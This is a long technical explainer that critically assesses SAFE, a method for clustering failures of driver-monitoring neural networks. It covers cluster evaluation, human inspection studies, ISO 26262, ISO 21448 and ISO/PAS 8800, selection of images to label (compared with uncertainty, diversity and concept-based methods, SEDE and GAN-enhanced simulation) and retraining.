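Images in a cluster can have similar values for a setting that has nothing to do with the failure, such as the panorama reflected in the eye. For the next check, the group therefore considered only settings that could plausibly confuse the network and listed "unsafe values" for them, such as the angles that separate two classes and the positions in which part of the face is hidden. A cluster counts as explanatory if one of these settings has a variance reduction above 50% and a cluster average close to an unsafe value.

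The medians of 86%, 100% and 90% are less convincing than they look, because an average can easily be close to an unsafe value by chance. For gaze and head angles, an average is close if it lies within a quarter of the width of its subrange from an unsafe value. If the subranges run from one unsafe value to the next, a quarter at each end qualifies, so half of the whole range counts as close. The head-pose network has two such settings, the horizontal and vertical angles of the head. A cluster that is tight in both but sits at a random place in the range therefore has a 75% chance of counting as explanatory (1 − 0.5²). SAFE's 90% and HUDD's 88% are modest improvements on that baseline.

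Some values on the list are also odd choices. For HPD, they include a head angle of 0 degrees, the middle position. This pose is the easiest to recognise, so a cluster near it would count as explained even though the pose doesn't explain the failures.

The group left FLD out of this check because its failures often depend on a combination of settings. For example, a head position and a light angle that would each be safe alone can together cast a shadow on the face. Failures in the other three networks could also depend on combinations, and checking one setting at a time would not reveal this.

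The last check measures how many of the unsafe values have at least one cluster. SAFE covered 92%, 64% and 80% of them for GD, OC and HPD, and HUDD covered 71%, 50% and 60%. The figure for OC is low because both methods missed gaze angles on the borders between gaze classes. This is not a real failure, since OC only has to decide whether an eye is open and those borders are irrelevant to that task. For the same reason, the OC results offer little support for SAFE's lead. In the run that the paper shows in detail, SAFE covered ten values and HUDD seven, but two of the extra three were gaze angles.

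HPD's gaps are more worrying, because a safety engineer would particularly want the method to find cases where the driver's face has nearly disappeared from view. In the run shown, neither method covered the head turned fully to one side or tipped fully down. Attaoui and colleagues think SAFE sometimes puts these images in the wrong cluster because the eyes and the shape of the head are hard to see. They add that clusters with a variance reduction below 50% do reflect the two positions.

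### Clusters of correctly handled images as a control

Random groups are too easy a comparison for SAFE. Any method that sorts pictures by appearance will produce clusters with similar head angles or lighting, whether or not the network failed on those pictures. A 90% reduction in variance rules out chance, but SAFE may still have found ordinary visual groups unrelated to the failures.

Clustering images that the network handles correctly would test that possibility. The engineer takes as many correct images as there are failures, runs them through the same extractor, PCA and DBSCAN procedure, and calculates the same scores. HPD has only 1,245 correct test images, so the engineer would use 1,245 of its 1,580 failures. GD has more than 127,000 correct images to choose from. The clusters in the two sets should be similar in size, because small clusters score better on variance.

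Suppose 90% of HPD's failure clusters are explanatory. If 88% of the clusters of images the network got right are explanatory too, the score comes from the way SAFE groups images and from the generous definition of "close". If only 50% are, failures do gather around the unsafe values. The SAFE paper does not report this comparison.

For the gaze network, existing figures allow a rough version of the comparison without clustering. As calculated earlier, the zones close to a border cover about half of all gaze angles but contain 89% of the failures. If the test images are spread evenly over the angles, the network fails on about 7.2% of the images in those zones and 0.9% of the others, so a gaze close to a border is about eight times as likely to produce a failure. This is stronger evidence about a cause than the finding that 86% of clusters count as explanatory.

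The engineer can make the same comparison for any cluster whose common feature the simulator records. The comparison can mislead if two settings are correlated, for example if faces turned to the left also tend to be darker. To separate the two, the engineer can generate the same faces again with the lamp moved and the head in the same position. Without a simulator, the remaining test is to retrain the network on images that match one cluster and see whether the failures in that cluster, in particular, go away.

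## Inspecting the clusters and judging the hazard

Engineers have to identify a possible cause before they can test it by simulation or retraining. In SAFE, an engineer does this by inspecting the clusters. The software saves each cluster's images in a separate folder and turns them into an animated GIF. The engineer looks at a few of the images and writes down what they share, such as "the right eye is out of view". A team that has to show that a car is safe cannot skip this step, but Attaoui and colleagues point out that a team that only wants higher accuracy can, because SAFE picks retraining images without it.

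### The number of images to inspect

The SAFE paper assumes that an engineer looks at five images per cluster. HPD, the head-pose network, had a median of 24 clusters and 1,519 failing images over ten trainings, so the engineer would look at 24 × 5 = 120 images, or 7.9% of the failures. Across the six networks, the number of images to inspect ranges from 10 for OD, with 2 clusters, to 320 for FLD, with 64.

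OC, the network that classifies eyes as open or closed, requires inspecting the largest share of failing images. It has 26 clusters drawn from only 492 failing images, so inspecting five images per cluster covers about 26% of them. The paper reports this figure as the top of the range, but it is the median of OC's ten runs, one of which reached 29.62%.

### The study behind the figure of five

The choice of five images is based on a survey of 19 doctoral students in Luxembourg and Ottawa. All had a master's degree in computer science or engineering, and a few worked on safety. Each student answered three questions, each about a different network, with 5, 10 and 15 images drawn at random from a cluster. From a list, the students ticked the sentence that described the images' common feature, such as "The eyes are looking middle centre", or chose "None of the above". The table gives the share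 of correct answers.

| Network | 5 images | 10 images | 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD (gaze) | 80% | 88% | 67% |
| OC (eye open or closed) | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| HPD (head pose) | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 74% |

The overall scores do not differ significantly (p = 1 for 5 against 10 images, and 0.4 for 5 against 15). With 19 students, 89% is 17 correct answers and 74% is 14. The true rate behind 17 out of 19 could be from about 69% to 97%. The study found no sign that five images are worse than fifteen, but it is too small to show that they are as good.

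Attaoui and colleagues suggest that a larger set of images is harder to take in and more likely to include some that don't fit. At the 97% purity mentioned earlier, the chance that every image shows the main cause falls from 86% with five images to 63% with fifteen. Someone who insists on a feature common to every image may then reject the right answer, so it is safer to look for one that most of the images share.

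The list of answers made the task easier than real inspection. A student only had to recognise the right sentence, while an engineer has to think of the explanation, and a list would include a reflection on one lens only if somebody had already suspected it. The sentences also came from the "unsafe values" that the group had used to score its clusters. A correct answer therefore shows that the student spotted the simulator setting the images share, but not that this setting made the network fail.

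No safety engineers took part. The paper explains that safety experts usually have no training in neural networks and network experts usually know little about safety, so it would be hard to find enough people who know both. It calls 89% a lower bound for experienced practitioners. This is plausible for GD and OC, whose close-up pictures of eyes confuse newcomers, but experience could also lead engineers to see the causes they already expect. IEE's own experts, including safety engineers, confirmed in meetings that the results were useful, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement. The students did not judge how dangerous any cluster was.

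### Descriptions that fit the images but not the network

In a harder test, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors, and then looked for groups of images it performed badly on. Domino and PlaneSpot, which use both correct and failing images, each supplied 20 groups. Another 20 groups, made up of randomly chosen failures, served as a baseline.

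Fifteen computer science students looked at 12 groups each. For each group, they saw 20 images with the failures outlined in red and described in their own words where the network does badly. This produced 180 descriptions, three for each group. For one group, for example, all three students identified "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then checked whether the descriptions were true. They used CLIP to find photographs that might match a description, confirmed up to 40 of them by eye, and measured the network's accuracy on those. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the same object in general. For example, if the network finds 75% of all broccoli, it would have to find at most 55% of the broccoli on pizza. The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for each of 136 descriptions, which was enough to judge them.

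| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random failures was statistically significant. Some individual verdicts are probably wrong, because an accuracy of 50% measured on 15 photographs has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

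Most important for SAFE, descriptions that fit their images well were no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the problem in the zebra example, that searching for errors can make a group look worse than it is. A SAFE cluster is even more prone to this because it contains only failures.

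The students also disagreed with each other. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Two careful engineers might therefore describe the same cluster differently.

The SAFE study's 89% is higher than the 51% for all the descriptions checked here mostly because the SAFE students had to say what the images share. Johnson and colleagues' students had to say where the network fails, which is what a safety engineer needs to know. Tightly cropped faces vary less than everyday photographs, so the carmaker might do better than 51%, but it has no grounds for assuming 89%.

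The students in the study took 30 to 55 minutes for 12 groups, including the instructions, or about 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group. At that pace, FLD's 64 clusters would take roughly three to five hours, which is short enough for the carmaker to check every description.

### Checking a description

For one cluster, the work could go as follows:

1. Pick five images at random and write down the feature that most of them share. A second person does the same without seeing the first description. If the two differ, keep both for now.
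2. Look for the feature in 20 more images from the cluster. If all five of the first images show it, the share in the whole cluster could still be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). If all 20 new images show it, that limit rises to 86%.
3. Collect images with the feature from outside the cluster, including ones the network got right, and calculate the failure rate.
4. Look for exceptions, meaning images that have the feature but that the network handles correctly. Johnson and colleagues recommend this kind of counter-evidence because people tend to look for examples that support what they already believe.

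The third step can overturn a convincing description. Suppose HPD's test set has 40 faces with the right eye hidden, and the network fails on 24 of them, or 60%. HPD fails on 56% of all its test images, so a hidden eye makes little difference. Johnson and colleagues' 20-point rule would require a failure rate of at least 76%, or 31 of the 40 faces. A 60% rate would be alarming for the gaze network, which fails on 4% of its images.

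The fourth step can make a description more precise. If the network correctly classifies most faces with a hidden right eye but fails when the hair also covers the cheek, the engineer should rewrite the description and repeat the third step. People can disagree about which images match words such as "turned" and "dim", so it helps to add a number where one is available, such as "head turned more than 60 degrees". *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) presents SEDE, a related method that produces descriptions as logical conditions on a simulator's settings.

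### Descriptions written by a model

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, can write the first description in seconds. Johnson and colleagues preferred to use people, partly because Gao and colleagues had found in 2022 that models often described groups of images in nonsensical ways. Models have improved a great deal since, so that finding is weak evidence of how often a current one would be wrong. More recently, Alblas and colleagues got mixed results from GPT-5 mini, which produced overlapping descriptions for the military vehicles.

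The carmaker can measure the model's error rate on its own images. It can blur 30 faces, darken another 30 and cover the mouth in a third set, then count how often the model names the right change. Each set has one obvious feature, so a model that fails this easy test is not worth using on real clusters.

A description written by a model needs the same checks as one written by a person, preferably not done by the same model. If a model wrongly describes every turned head as "one eye hidden", it will probably make the same mistake when it searches the test set for hidden eyes. The measured failure rate would then be the rate for turned heads, and the mistake would not be visible in the result. Having a person label 40 of the images avoids this and takes little time.

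### How often it happens and what harm follows

The engineer next records how often the situation occurs on the road. The test set usually can't provide this number. The SAFE simulators draw their settings evenly across a range, so extreme head angles are probably far more common in the test images than among real drivers.

Recordings of real drivers are a better source. Suppose they show that one eye is out of the camera's view for 1% of driving time, and the network fails on half of those images. An hour of driving then includes 36 seconds with a hidden eye and 18 seconds of wrong answers. A system that averages its readings over a second or two may never react to errors in scattered single frames, but it probably will react to errors that last several seconds without a break.

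The harm depends on which wrong answer the network gives. If it labels a turned head "straight", the car may fail to warn a driver who is looking away. If it labels a straight head "turned left", the driver gets a false alarm, which is less dangerous, although frequent false alarms may lead people to switch the system off. The engineer should count the wrong answers in each cluster by type, because a cluster with 30 missed warnings can deserve more attention than one with 100 false alarms.

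The hazard also depends on how the car uses the network's output. A wrong head-pose estimate is a nuisance if it only triggers a chime, but it could be serious if the car uses it to decide whether the driver is ready to take back control. The network's supplier may not know how the car will use the estimate, so the carmaker has to make this part of the judgement.

### New data or a new specification

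The last entry in the record is a countermeasure. Countermeasures differ widely, and the table adds unlikely face positions to the three SAFE examples from the first section:

| Common feature | Likely fault | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose near the border between two classes | No such images in the training set | Add images near the border |
| One eye hidden | Too few such images, or too little information in the picture | Add images, then consider a second camera |
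| Eyes looking at the middle | No class for this direction | Add a class and relabel the images |
| Unlikely face position | The simulator produces unrealistic images | Restrict the simulator's settings |

The first two rows start with new data. The missing gaze class requires a change to the specification, the description of what the network should do. Relabelling is easy here because the simulator records the distance between the centres of the pupil and the iris, and a distance below 11.5 pixels means the eye is looking at the middle. Other parts of the car may also need changes, since any program that expects eight gaze directions now has to handle a ninth.

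Near misses at the border between classes may also be a specification problem. If the car responds the same way to "top left" and "top centre", the team could accept either answer near the border and avoid labelling new images. If only one triggers a warning, the team needs those images.

If no driver's face could be in the position an image shows, the failure is irrelevant and the image should be removed from the test set. But some positions that look unlikely in a simulator do occur, such as when a driver reaches for something on the back seat. Removing those images would hide a real danger while improving the reported accuracy. Inspectors should record the reason for removing any image.

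### What the safety standards ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to the carmaker. The first two require engineers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe and design countermeasures. Attaoui and colleagues present SAFE as a way to meet this requirement.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Its third part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers the concept phase, in which engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The 2018 edition is still current. Work on a revision began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

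A network that misreads a half-hidden face may not be malfunctioning in this sense, because every part of it can be working as built. This kind of weakness falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". These can be insufficiencies of specification, such as the missing gaze class in the SAFE examples, or of performance, such as the weakness with the hidden eye. The SAFE paper cites an earlier, provisional version of this standard.

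The third document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts the other two standards to AI and concentrates on machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, but both remain current.

Inspected clusters fit well into ISO/PAS 8800. A list of checked descriptions and failure rates would belong under its clause on safety analysis based on test results. Under the clause on safety analysis of datasets, the engineer could report that the training set has no head poses near the class borders. The document is meant to help a team build an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the clusters can be part of the evidence.

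A cluster of failing images can't establish how dangerous the failures are, because it contains no information about the speed of the car or whether the driver could still react. ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and assigns it to work on the whole vehicle under other standards. ISO also considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI are so varied and change so quickly. The carmaker therefore has to justify its own limit on failures when an eye is hidden. The absence of a cluster is weak evidence of safety, because the test set may not include the situation or the clustering may have left those images among the noise points.

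The carmaker would also have to make its own case for trusting SAFE's clusters. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the tools that support safety work, but its scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. SAFE is such a tool because it uses VGG-16 to determine which failures look alike. The carmaker could, for example, introduce known causes of failure into its own images and report how many SAFE finds.

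ISO/PAS 8800 lists re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment together with retraining, so each round of retraining involves more work than labelling images and training the network. This is a good reason to choose the new images carefully the first time.

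## Choosing which new images to label

Labelling real photographs is expensive, so SAFE chooses only a small part of the improvement set (the pool of new images) for people to label.

### How SAFE selects images

SAFE turns each new image into a vector in the same way as the failing images. The selection then has four steps:

1. Find the core point nearest to each new image and assign the image to that core point's cluster.
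2. Calculate N, the total number of images to select.
3. Divide N among the clusters in proportion to the number of new images assigned to each.
4. Within each cluster, sort the new images by distance to their nearest core point and take the closest ones until the cluster's share is full.

HUDD instead compares new images with each cluster's medoid, the image with the smallest average distance to the others. This works less well for a long cluster, such as one of heads turned between 10 and 60 degrees. The medoid might be a head at 35 degrees, so new images from either end would look unrelated to the cluster. Core points can lie along the whole cluster, so an image from either end can still be close to one.

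Attaoui and colleagues want the selected images to represent the different types of image within a cluster, but step 4 does not guarantee this. Suppose SAFE has to select 70 images for the long cluster. If 70 new images are 0.1 from core points at the 10-degree end, and 100 are 0.2 from core points at the 60-degree end, SAFE selects only 10-degree images. Video makes the problem worse, because 70 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover little more than two seconds. An engineer can avoid this by taking the nearest new image to each core point in turn.

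### How many images it selects

SAFE calculates the total with this formula:

N = |test set| × sf × (1 − accuracy)

Here |test set| is the number of test images, and sf is a "selection factor" between 0 and 1. The group set sf to 0.3, the value it had used for HUDD. The test set size multiplied by (1 − accuracy) is the number of failing test images, so N is 30% of the failures. For OC, the open-or-closed-eye network, N is 4,232 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.8803), or about 152, though the paper reports 153.

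Some of the other reported sizes are further from the formula:

| Network | Formula | SAFE, reported | HUDD, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD (gaze) | 1,611 | 1,648 | 1,615 |
| OC (eye open or closed) | 152 | 153 | 160 |
| HPD (head pose) | 474 | 438 | 481 |
| FLD (face landmarks) | 466 | 659 | 502 |
| TS (traffic signs) | 695 | 597 | 704 |
| OD (eyeglasses) | 251 | 212 | 258 |

Rounding could explain HUDD's figures. If HUDD rounds each cluster's share up to a whole image, it adds about half an image per cluster on average. For FLD's 71 clusters, that is about 36 extra images, which matches the difference in the table.

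SAFE's figures are harder to explain. N depends on the number of failing images, which varied over the ten trainings of each network except FLD. HPD had between 1,371 and 2,089 failures, which gives an N between 411 and 627, so 438 is plausible. But TS always had at least 2,239 failures and OD at least 758, so their selected sets should have had at least 672 and 227 images respectively. FLD was trained only once, and its 659 images are 41% more than the formula gives. They are also 31% more than HUDD selected for the same network, although the paper calls the set sizes comparable.

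The worked example for HPD mistakenly gives OC's accuracy of 88.03%, and its set size doesn't match the formula either. In the example, SAFE selects 154 images from a pool of 4,103, but the formula gives 474 with HPD's real accuracy and about 101 with the mistaken one. OC's selected set had 153 images, so the passage may mix up the two networks. OC's figures from the table are better for checking a new implementation of SAFE.

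The formula is at best a starting point for a labelling budget. If the carmaker tests the same network on twice as many images, N doubles, although the network needs no more training. For a very accurate network, N can be too small to be useful. At 99% accuracy on 2,825 test images, N is 8, which would leave most of HPD's 24 clusters without any new images.

### Dividing the labels among the clusters

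Suppose the carmaker has 1,000 new images, and SAFE assigns 700 to cluster A, 250 to cluster B and 50 to cluster C. If N is 100, the clusters' shares are 70, 25 and 5. (The paper's step-by-step listing describes a share as N "over" the proportion of images, which would give cluster A 143 images. The formula in its text multiplies, so the shares add up to N.)

This division depends on which images are in the pool. Attaoui and colleagues assume that failures are spread over the clusters in roughly the same way in the pool and the test set. Even if that is true, few of the labeled images will show a rare but dangerous cause of failure. If cluster C contains the faces with one eye hidden, the network will be retrained on only five new examples of them.

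HUDD compensates for this after labelling. It balances the selected set by copying randomly chosen images from the smaller clusters, a technique called bootstrap resampling. To bring cluster C up to 70 images, it would use each of the five faces about 14 times. Copying requires no extra labels and gives the rare cause more influence on training, but the network may memorise the five faces.

The carmaker could instead weight each cluster by the hazard recorded during inspection. If it gives cluster C a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, the weighted counts are 700, 250 and 500, and the shares become about 48, 17 and 35. The network then trains on 35 different hidden-eye faces for the same total cost. SAFE does not include such weights, and the engineer has to justify the choice of 10. Guaranteeing every cluster a minimum, such as 15 images, is simpler and has a similar effect.

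### Whether unrelated images stay out

According to the SAFE paper, the algorithm leaves out new images that fail for reasons not seen in the test set, because those images are far from every core point. But the algorithm assigns every new image to a cluster, however far away the nearest core point is, and only ranks images by distance, without setting a maximum.

Suppose only two of the 50 images in cluster C show a hidden eye. The cluster's share is still five, so SAFE selects those two and three unrelated images.

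How often SAFE selects unrelated images depends on the size of the pool. Because the shares are proportional, SAFE selects the same fraction of every cluster, which is N divided by the number of new images. For HPD, it selects 438 of 4,103 images, or about 11%. Unrelated images therefore stay out as long as at least 11% of the new images in each cluster belong there and lie closest to the core points. If the pool had only 600 images, SAFE would select 73% of every cluster, probably including many unrelated images.

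A distance limit would solve this. The ε that DBSCAN used to form the clusters is a natural choice. If too few new images fall within the limit, the engineer can collect more instead of filling the share with unrelated images.

Attaoui and colleagues see leaving out new kinds of failure as an advantage because they assume that the test set represents real conditions. This assumption is risky for a carmaker whose test set has no drivers in sunglasses, because SAFE may rank images of such drivers last if the new pool includes them. Drawing perhaps a tenth of the images to be labeled at random from the whole pool would be sensible, since these can reveal failures that no cluster represents.

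An image can also resemble a failure without being one. The gaze network fails on only an estimated 7% of images close to a border between classes. It may fail more often on images very close to a core point. After labelling the selected images, the engineer can check this by running the network on them.

### Selecting by uncertainty

Other methods choose images by how the network responds to them or by how much the images differ from each other. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty methods, diversity methods and hybrids of the two. The table lists the main examples and the access each needs to the network under test and its training data.

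| Method | Images it prefers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Similar to known failures | Final outputs on the test set |
| Margin and DeepGini | Those with close confidence scores | Confidence scores |
| DATIS | Similar to training images of another class | An inner layer and the labelled training set |
| DuFP | Similar to another class, or unusual for the predicted one | An inner layer and the labelled training set |
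| Geometric diversity | Different from each other | None |
| Concept-based diversity with margin | Uncertain, with varied content | Confidence scores, an inner layer and the training images |
| CAFD | Likely to fail, judging by several signals | Confidence scores, inner layers and the labelled training set |

The margin is the difference between the two highest confidence scores. If the head-pose network gives "turned left" a score of 0.55 and "straight" 0.40, the margin is 0.15, and the method ranks this image ahead of one with a margin of 0.90. DeepGini subtracts the sum of the squares of all the scores from 1, and a higher result means more uncertainty. If the remaining 0.05 in this example goes to a single pose, the result is 1 − (0.3025 + 0.16 + 0.0025), or 0.535. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 would give about 0.04.

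These methods are fast and good at finding failures, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe them as less effective for improving a network. They tend to select many similar images close to the border between two classes. That could suit the gaze network, whose failures are mostly near a border, as long as the car responds differently to the two directions.

Uncertainty methods can also miss images that the network gets wrong with high confidence. To catch these, DATIS checks the network's answer against similar training images. Suppose the network classifies a face as "straight". If 20% of the weighted support from the nearest training images goes to "straight" and 70% to "turned left", DATIS gives the face a score of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which marks it as suspicious.

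DuFP adds a check for unusual images. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how densely the training images of each class surround a new image in the network's second-to-last layer. An ambiguity score compares the density for the predicted class with that for its strongest rival, and an atypicality score measures how low the density for the predicted class is. For example, a face photographed with a thermal camera might be far from the training images of "straight" and even further from those of every other pose. Its ambiguity would be low but its atypicality high, so a score combining the two could still flag it.

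Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods on six image and text benchmarks, using clean, corrupted and deliberately manipulated inputs. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. The main measure was how early the failing inputs appeared in each method's ranking. A method can do well on this measure by putting many near-identical failures at the top, so the result is weak evidence about which images are best for retraining.

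### Selecting for diversity

Diversity methods avoid near-duplicates by choosing images that differ from each other. Geometric diversity, for example, measures the volume that a set of feature vectors spans. It can use vectors from an outside feature extractor, so the carmaker can apply it without access to the network. On its own, though, it may select many images the network already handles correctly. It is also slow, because the program has to compare many possible sets.

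Abbasishahkoo and colleagues propose a faster measure based on concepts, which are short descriptions such as "hat" or "window". They use CLIP or SigLIP, a similar model, to find the ten concepts that best match each image. They then measure how evenly a set of images covers the concepts, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is a concept's share of all the concepts found in the set. For simplicity, each image in this example has only one concept. A set of four images with the concepts "hat", "hat", "hat" and "sunglasses" has an entropy of 0.81. Four images with four different concepts have an entropy of 2, so that set is more diverse.

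The full method first picks the most uncertain images, as measured by the margin, and then uses concept diversity to choose the rest. It worked best when the uncertain images made up 5% to 20% of the labeling budget. To save time, it converts the network's internal features into approximate CLIP vectors instead of running CLIP on every new image. This shortcut requires access to the network's internals. A carmaker without that access could run CLIP directly on its 4,103 images and build the concept list from its own pictures. It would then need only the network's confidence scores.

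The group tested the method on three networks against six rivals, retraining each network five times for every combination of method and budget. The experiments took about 61 days. On ImageNet, the method's average "accuracy improvement percentage" was 38%, which was 5.7 percentage points above the next-best method. This measure is presumably relative, since a gain of 38 points of accuracy would be implausibly large for a well-trained network. The study is still more relevant here than tests that only count failures, because it measures improvement after retraining.

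Cabin photographs would be harder to handle than ImageNet. The group took its concepts from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated everyday photographs, and recommends a different list for specialised images. Nearly every picture of a driver would match "face" and "hair", so the carmaker would need to list concepts such as "right eye hidden" and check that CLIP can recognise them.

### Predicting failures from concepts

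*CAFD*, from the same group, uses concepts to predict failures. For each concept, it calculates a "concept failure ratio", the share of training images with that concept on which the network fails. If 400 training images show sunglasses and the network fails on 60 of them, the ratio is 15%. *CAFD* then uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine these ratios with the network's scores and a measure of support from similar training images.

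The paper measures how many distinct faults each method finds, counting each cluster of similar failures as one fault. When each method selected 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images (1%), CAFD found about 405 distinct faults, a score of 0.81, and the best rival found about 380, a score of 0.76. The paper describes this as a 21% improvement because it divides the five-point difference by the 24 points between the rival's score and a perfect 1. The study did not retrain the networks, and its faults are clusters of VGG-16 features, so it is uncertain whether each one has a separate cause.

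A failure ratio calculated from training images can also miss failures that appear only on new data. The head-pose network fails on about 890 of its 16,013 training images, but these all show faces it has trained on, so ratios calculated from them can't measure its failures on unfamiliar faces. The carmaker could instead calculate the ratios from its labelled test set, which requires only the network's final outputs.

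Neither concept study compared its method with SAFE, and Briand co-authored all three. A carmaker that can get confidence scores could compare the methods itself by giving each the same pool of images and the same number of labels.

### Images from the road and from simulators

No selection method can help if the pool contains no useful images. Recordings from real cars show real conditions, but capturing rare situations takes a lot of footage. If one eye is out of view for 1% of driving time, the carmaker needs about 3,500 randomly chosen frames to get 35 examples. Privacy can also restrict the use of recordings. Attaoui and colleagues left out IEE's field images because privacy agreements could have prevented them from publishing the data.

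The improvement sets for GD and OC contained more eyes generated with UnityEyes. Those for TS and OD contained photographs from the original collections that were in neither the training set nor the test set. Those for HPD and FLD came from running IEE's simulator with two new face models. An unfamiliar face plausibly caused many of the HPD and FLD networks' failures, so adding any images of new faces could help. Their gain in accuracy after retraining therefore might not be due to how SAFE selected the images.

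A simulator labels its images automatically, but a network's accuracy on simulated images may not predict its accuracy on real ones. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) trained three networks on simulated faces and then on a mix of simulated and real ones. The two head-pose networks were 87% and 85% accurate on simulated test images but only 52% and 51% accurate on real ones. The landmark network was more accurate on real images (80%) than on simulated ones (43%).

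### SEDE: generating images that match a failure

SEDE, the method that Fahmy and colleagues introduce in that paper, creates new simulated images for each cluster of real failures:

1. HUDD clusters the real failing images.
2. A search program looks for simulator settings that produce images belonging to a cluster. It first generates varied images, then similar images on which the network fails, and finally similar images that the network handles correctly.
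3. A rule-learning program called PART compares the settings behind the failing and correct images. In one example, it finds that the network fails if the head is turned more than about 50 degrees.
4. The simulator generates new images that fit the rules, and the network trains on them.

The search in step 2 uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random combinations of settings, such as head angle and lamp position, and measures how well the resulting images meet the goal. It then mixes and slightly changes the better combinations and repeats the process, for 100 rounds in the experiments. SEDE counts an image as part of a cluster if it is no further from the medoid than the cluster's most distant member, a kind of distance limit that SAFE lacks.

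Comparing very similar failing and correct images helps PART find the settings that distinguish them. But PART omits any setting that both groups share. If all the faces look upwards, for example, the rule may leave this out, even if looking up contributes to the failures. So for each setting that PART omits, SEDE adds the range of values found in the failing images.

This search takes a lot of computing time. IEE's simpler simulator takes 20 seconds per image, and its more detailed one takes 100 seconds. The three searches together took an average of 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the detailed one, apparently for each cluster.

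For retraining, Fahmy and colleagues combined the new images with all the real training images and 5% of the original simulated ones. They advise using at most about twice as many simulated images as real ones, because the network may otherwise learn features that real faces lack, such as unusually regular shapes. Retraining with SEDE raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

This figure is the best result, but it calls for caution. The real test images for both head-pose networks showed only one person, so the results are weak evidence about other drivers. SEDE also repeats the retraining several times and keeps the best network, so some of the gain is luck if that network is chosen using the test images.

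SEDE needs the network's internals because it relies on HUDD's heatmaps. A carmaker whose failing images come from a simulator can use a simpler version, because it already knows the settings behind each image. It can apply PART directly to the failing and correct images around each SAFE cluster, then generate new images from the resulting rules. Fahmy and colleagues note that rule learning alone may be enough for simulated test sets if there are enough failing images.

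### Making simulated images more realistic

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can narrow the gap between simulated and real images. It trains one network to produce images and another to tell them apart from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the first network's images more realistic.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Briand, 2024) presents a method that searches through simulator settings for scenes the network under test handles badly, then uses a GAN to turn them into realistic pictures. Briand tested the method in two case studies on a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Compared with rival methods, it produced the largest number of varied images on which the network was least accurate, and retraining on them improved accuracy the most. Briand recommends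 always adding a trained GAN to this kind of simulator-based search.

These results concern whole scenes, so they may not carry over to cropped faces. A GAN can also change the part of an image that determines its label. If it slightly opens a half-closed eye, the simulator's label "closed" may become wrong, and the network will train on the error. In a segmentation task, moving the edge of a pavement by a few pixels has the same effect. Generated images can make performance worse elsewhere, as Jain and colleagues' caption-based images did. Before retraining, a person should check a random sample of the altered images against their labels. Fifty would be enough to reveal a common error.

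## Retraining the network and measuring the gain

Once people have labelled the selected images, the engineer adds them to the original training set and trains the network on the combined set. For HPD, the head-pose network, the combined set has 16,013 old images and 438 new ones. The engineer then runs the retrained network on the test set and compares its accuracy with its accuracy before retraining.

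The training program processes the images in small batches. For each batch, it measures how wrong the network's answers are and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. An epoch is one pass through all the images.

### Why the old images stay in the training set

A network that trains only on new images can lose skills it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If the selected images mostly show turned heads, for example, the network can reduce its error on them by predicting "turned left" more often, even for drivers who face straight ahead. Attaoui and colleagues keep the original training set for this reason, but the new images then have little influence on retraining. HPD's 438 selected images make up 2.7% of the combined set, so a batch of 64 contains fewer than two of them on average.

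Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared retraining with and without the old data. They used networks that predict a steering angle from road images, and ten selection methods that each chose 50 to 200 images. Accuracy, which they defined here as 1 minus the root-mean-square error, rose by 3.7 percentage points on average with the old images and by 1.7 without them. (A summary line in the paper puts the gap at 3.06 points, but the table supports 2.06.)

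This whole advantage came from one of the eight test cases, in which half the test images contained small changes designed to fool the network. Across the other seven cases, accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points with the old images and 0.8 without them. The engineer should therefore treat keeping the old images as protection against forgetting and not expect it to increase the gain.

### Choices to fix in advance

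The best result from many training settings is partly luck, so it makes sense to choose the settings before the first run.

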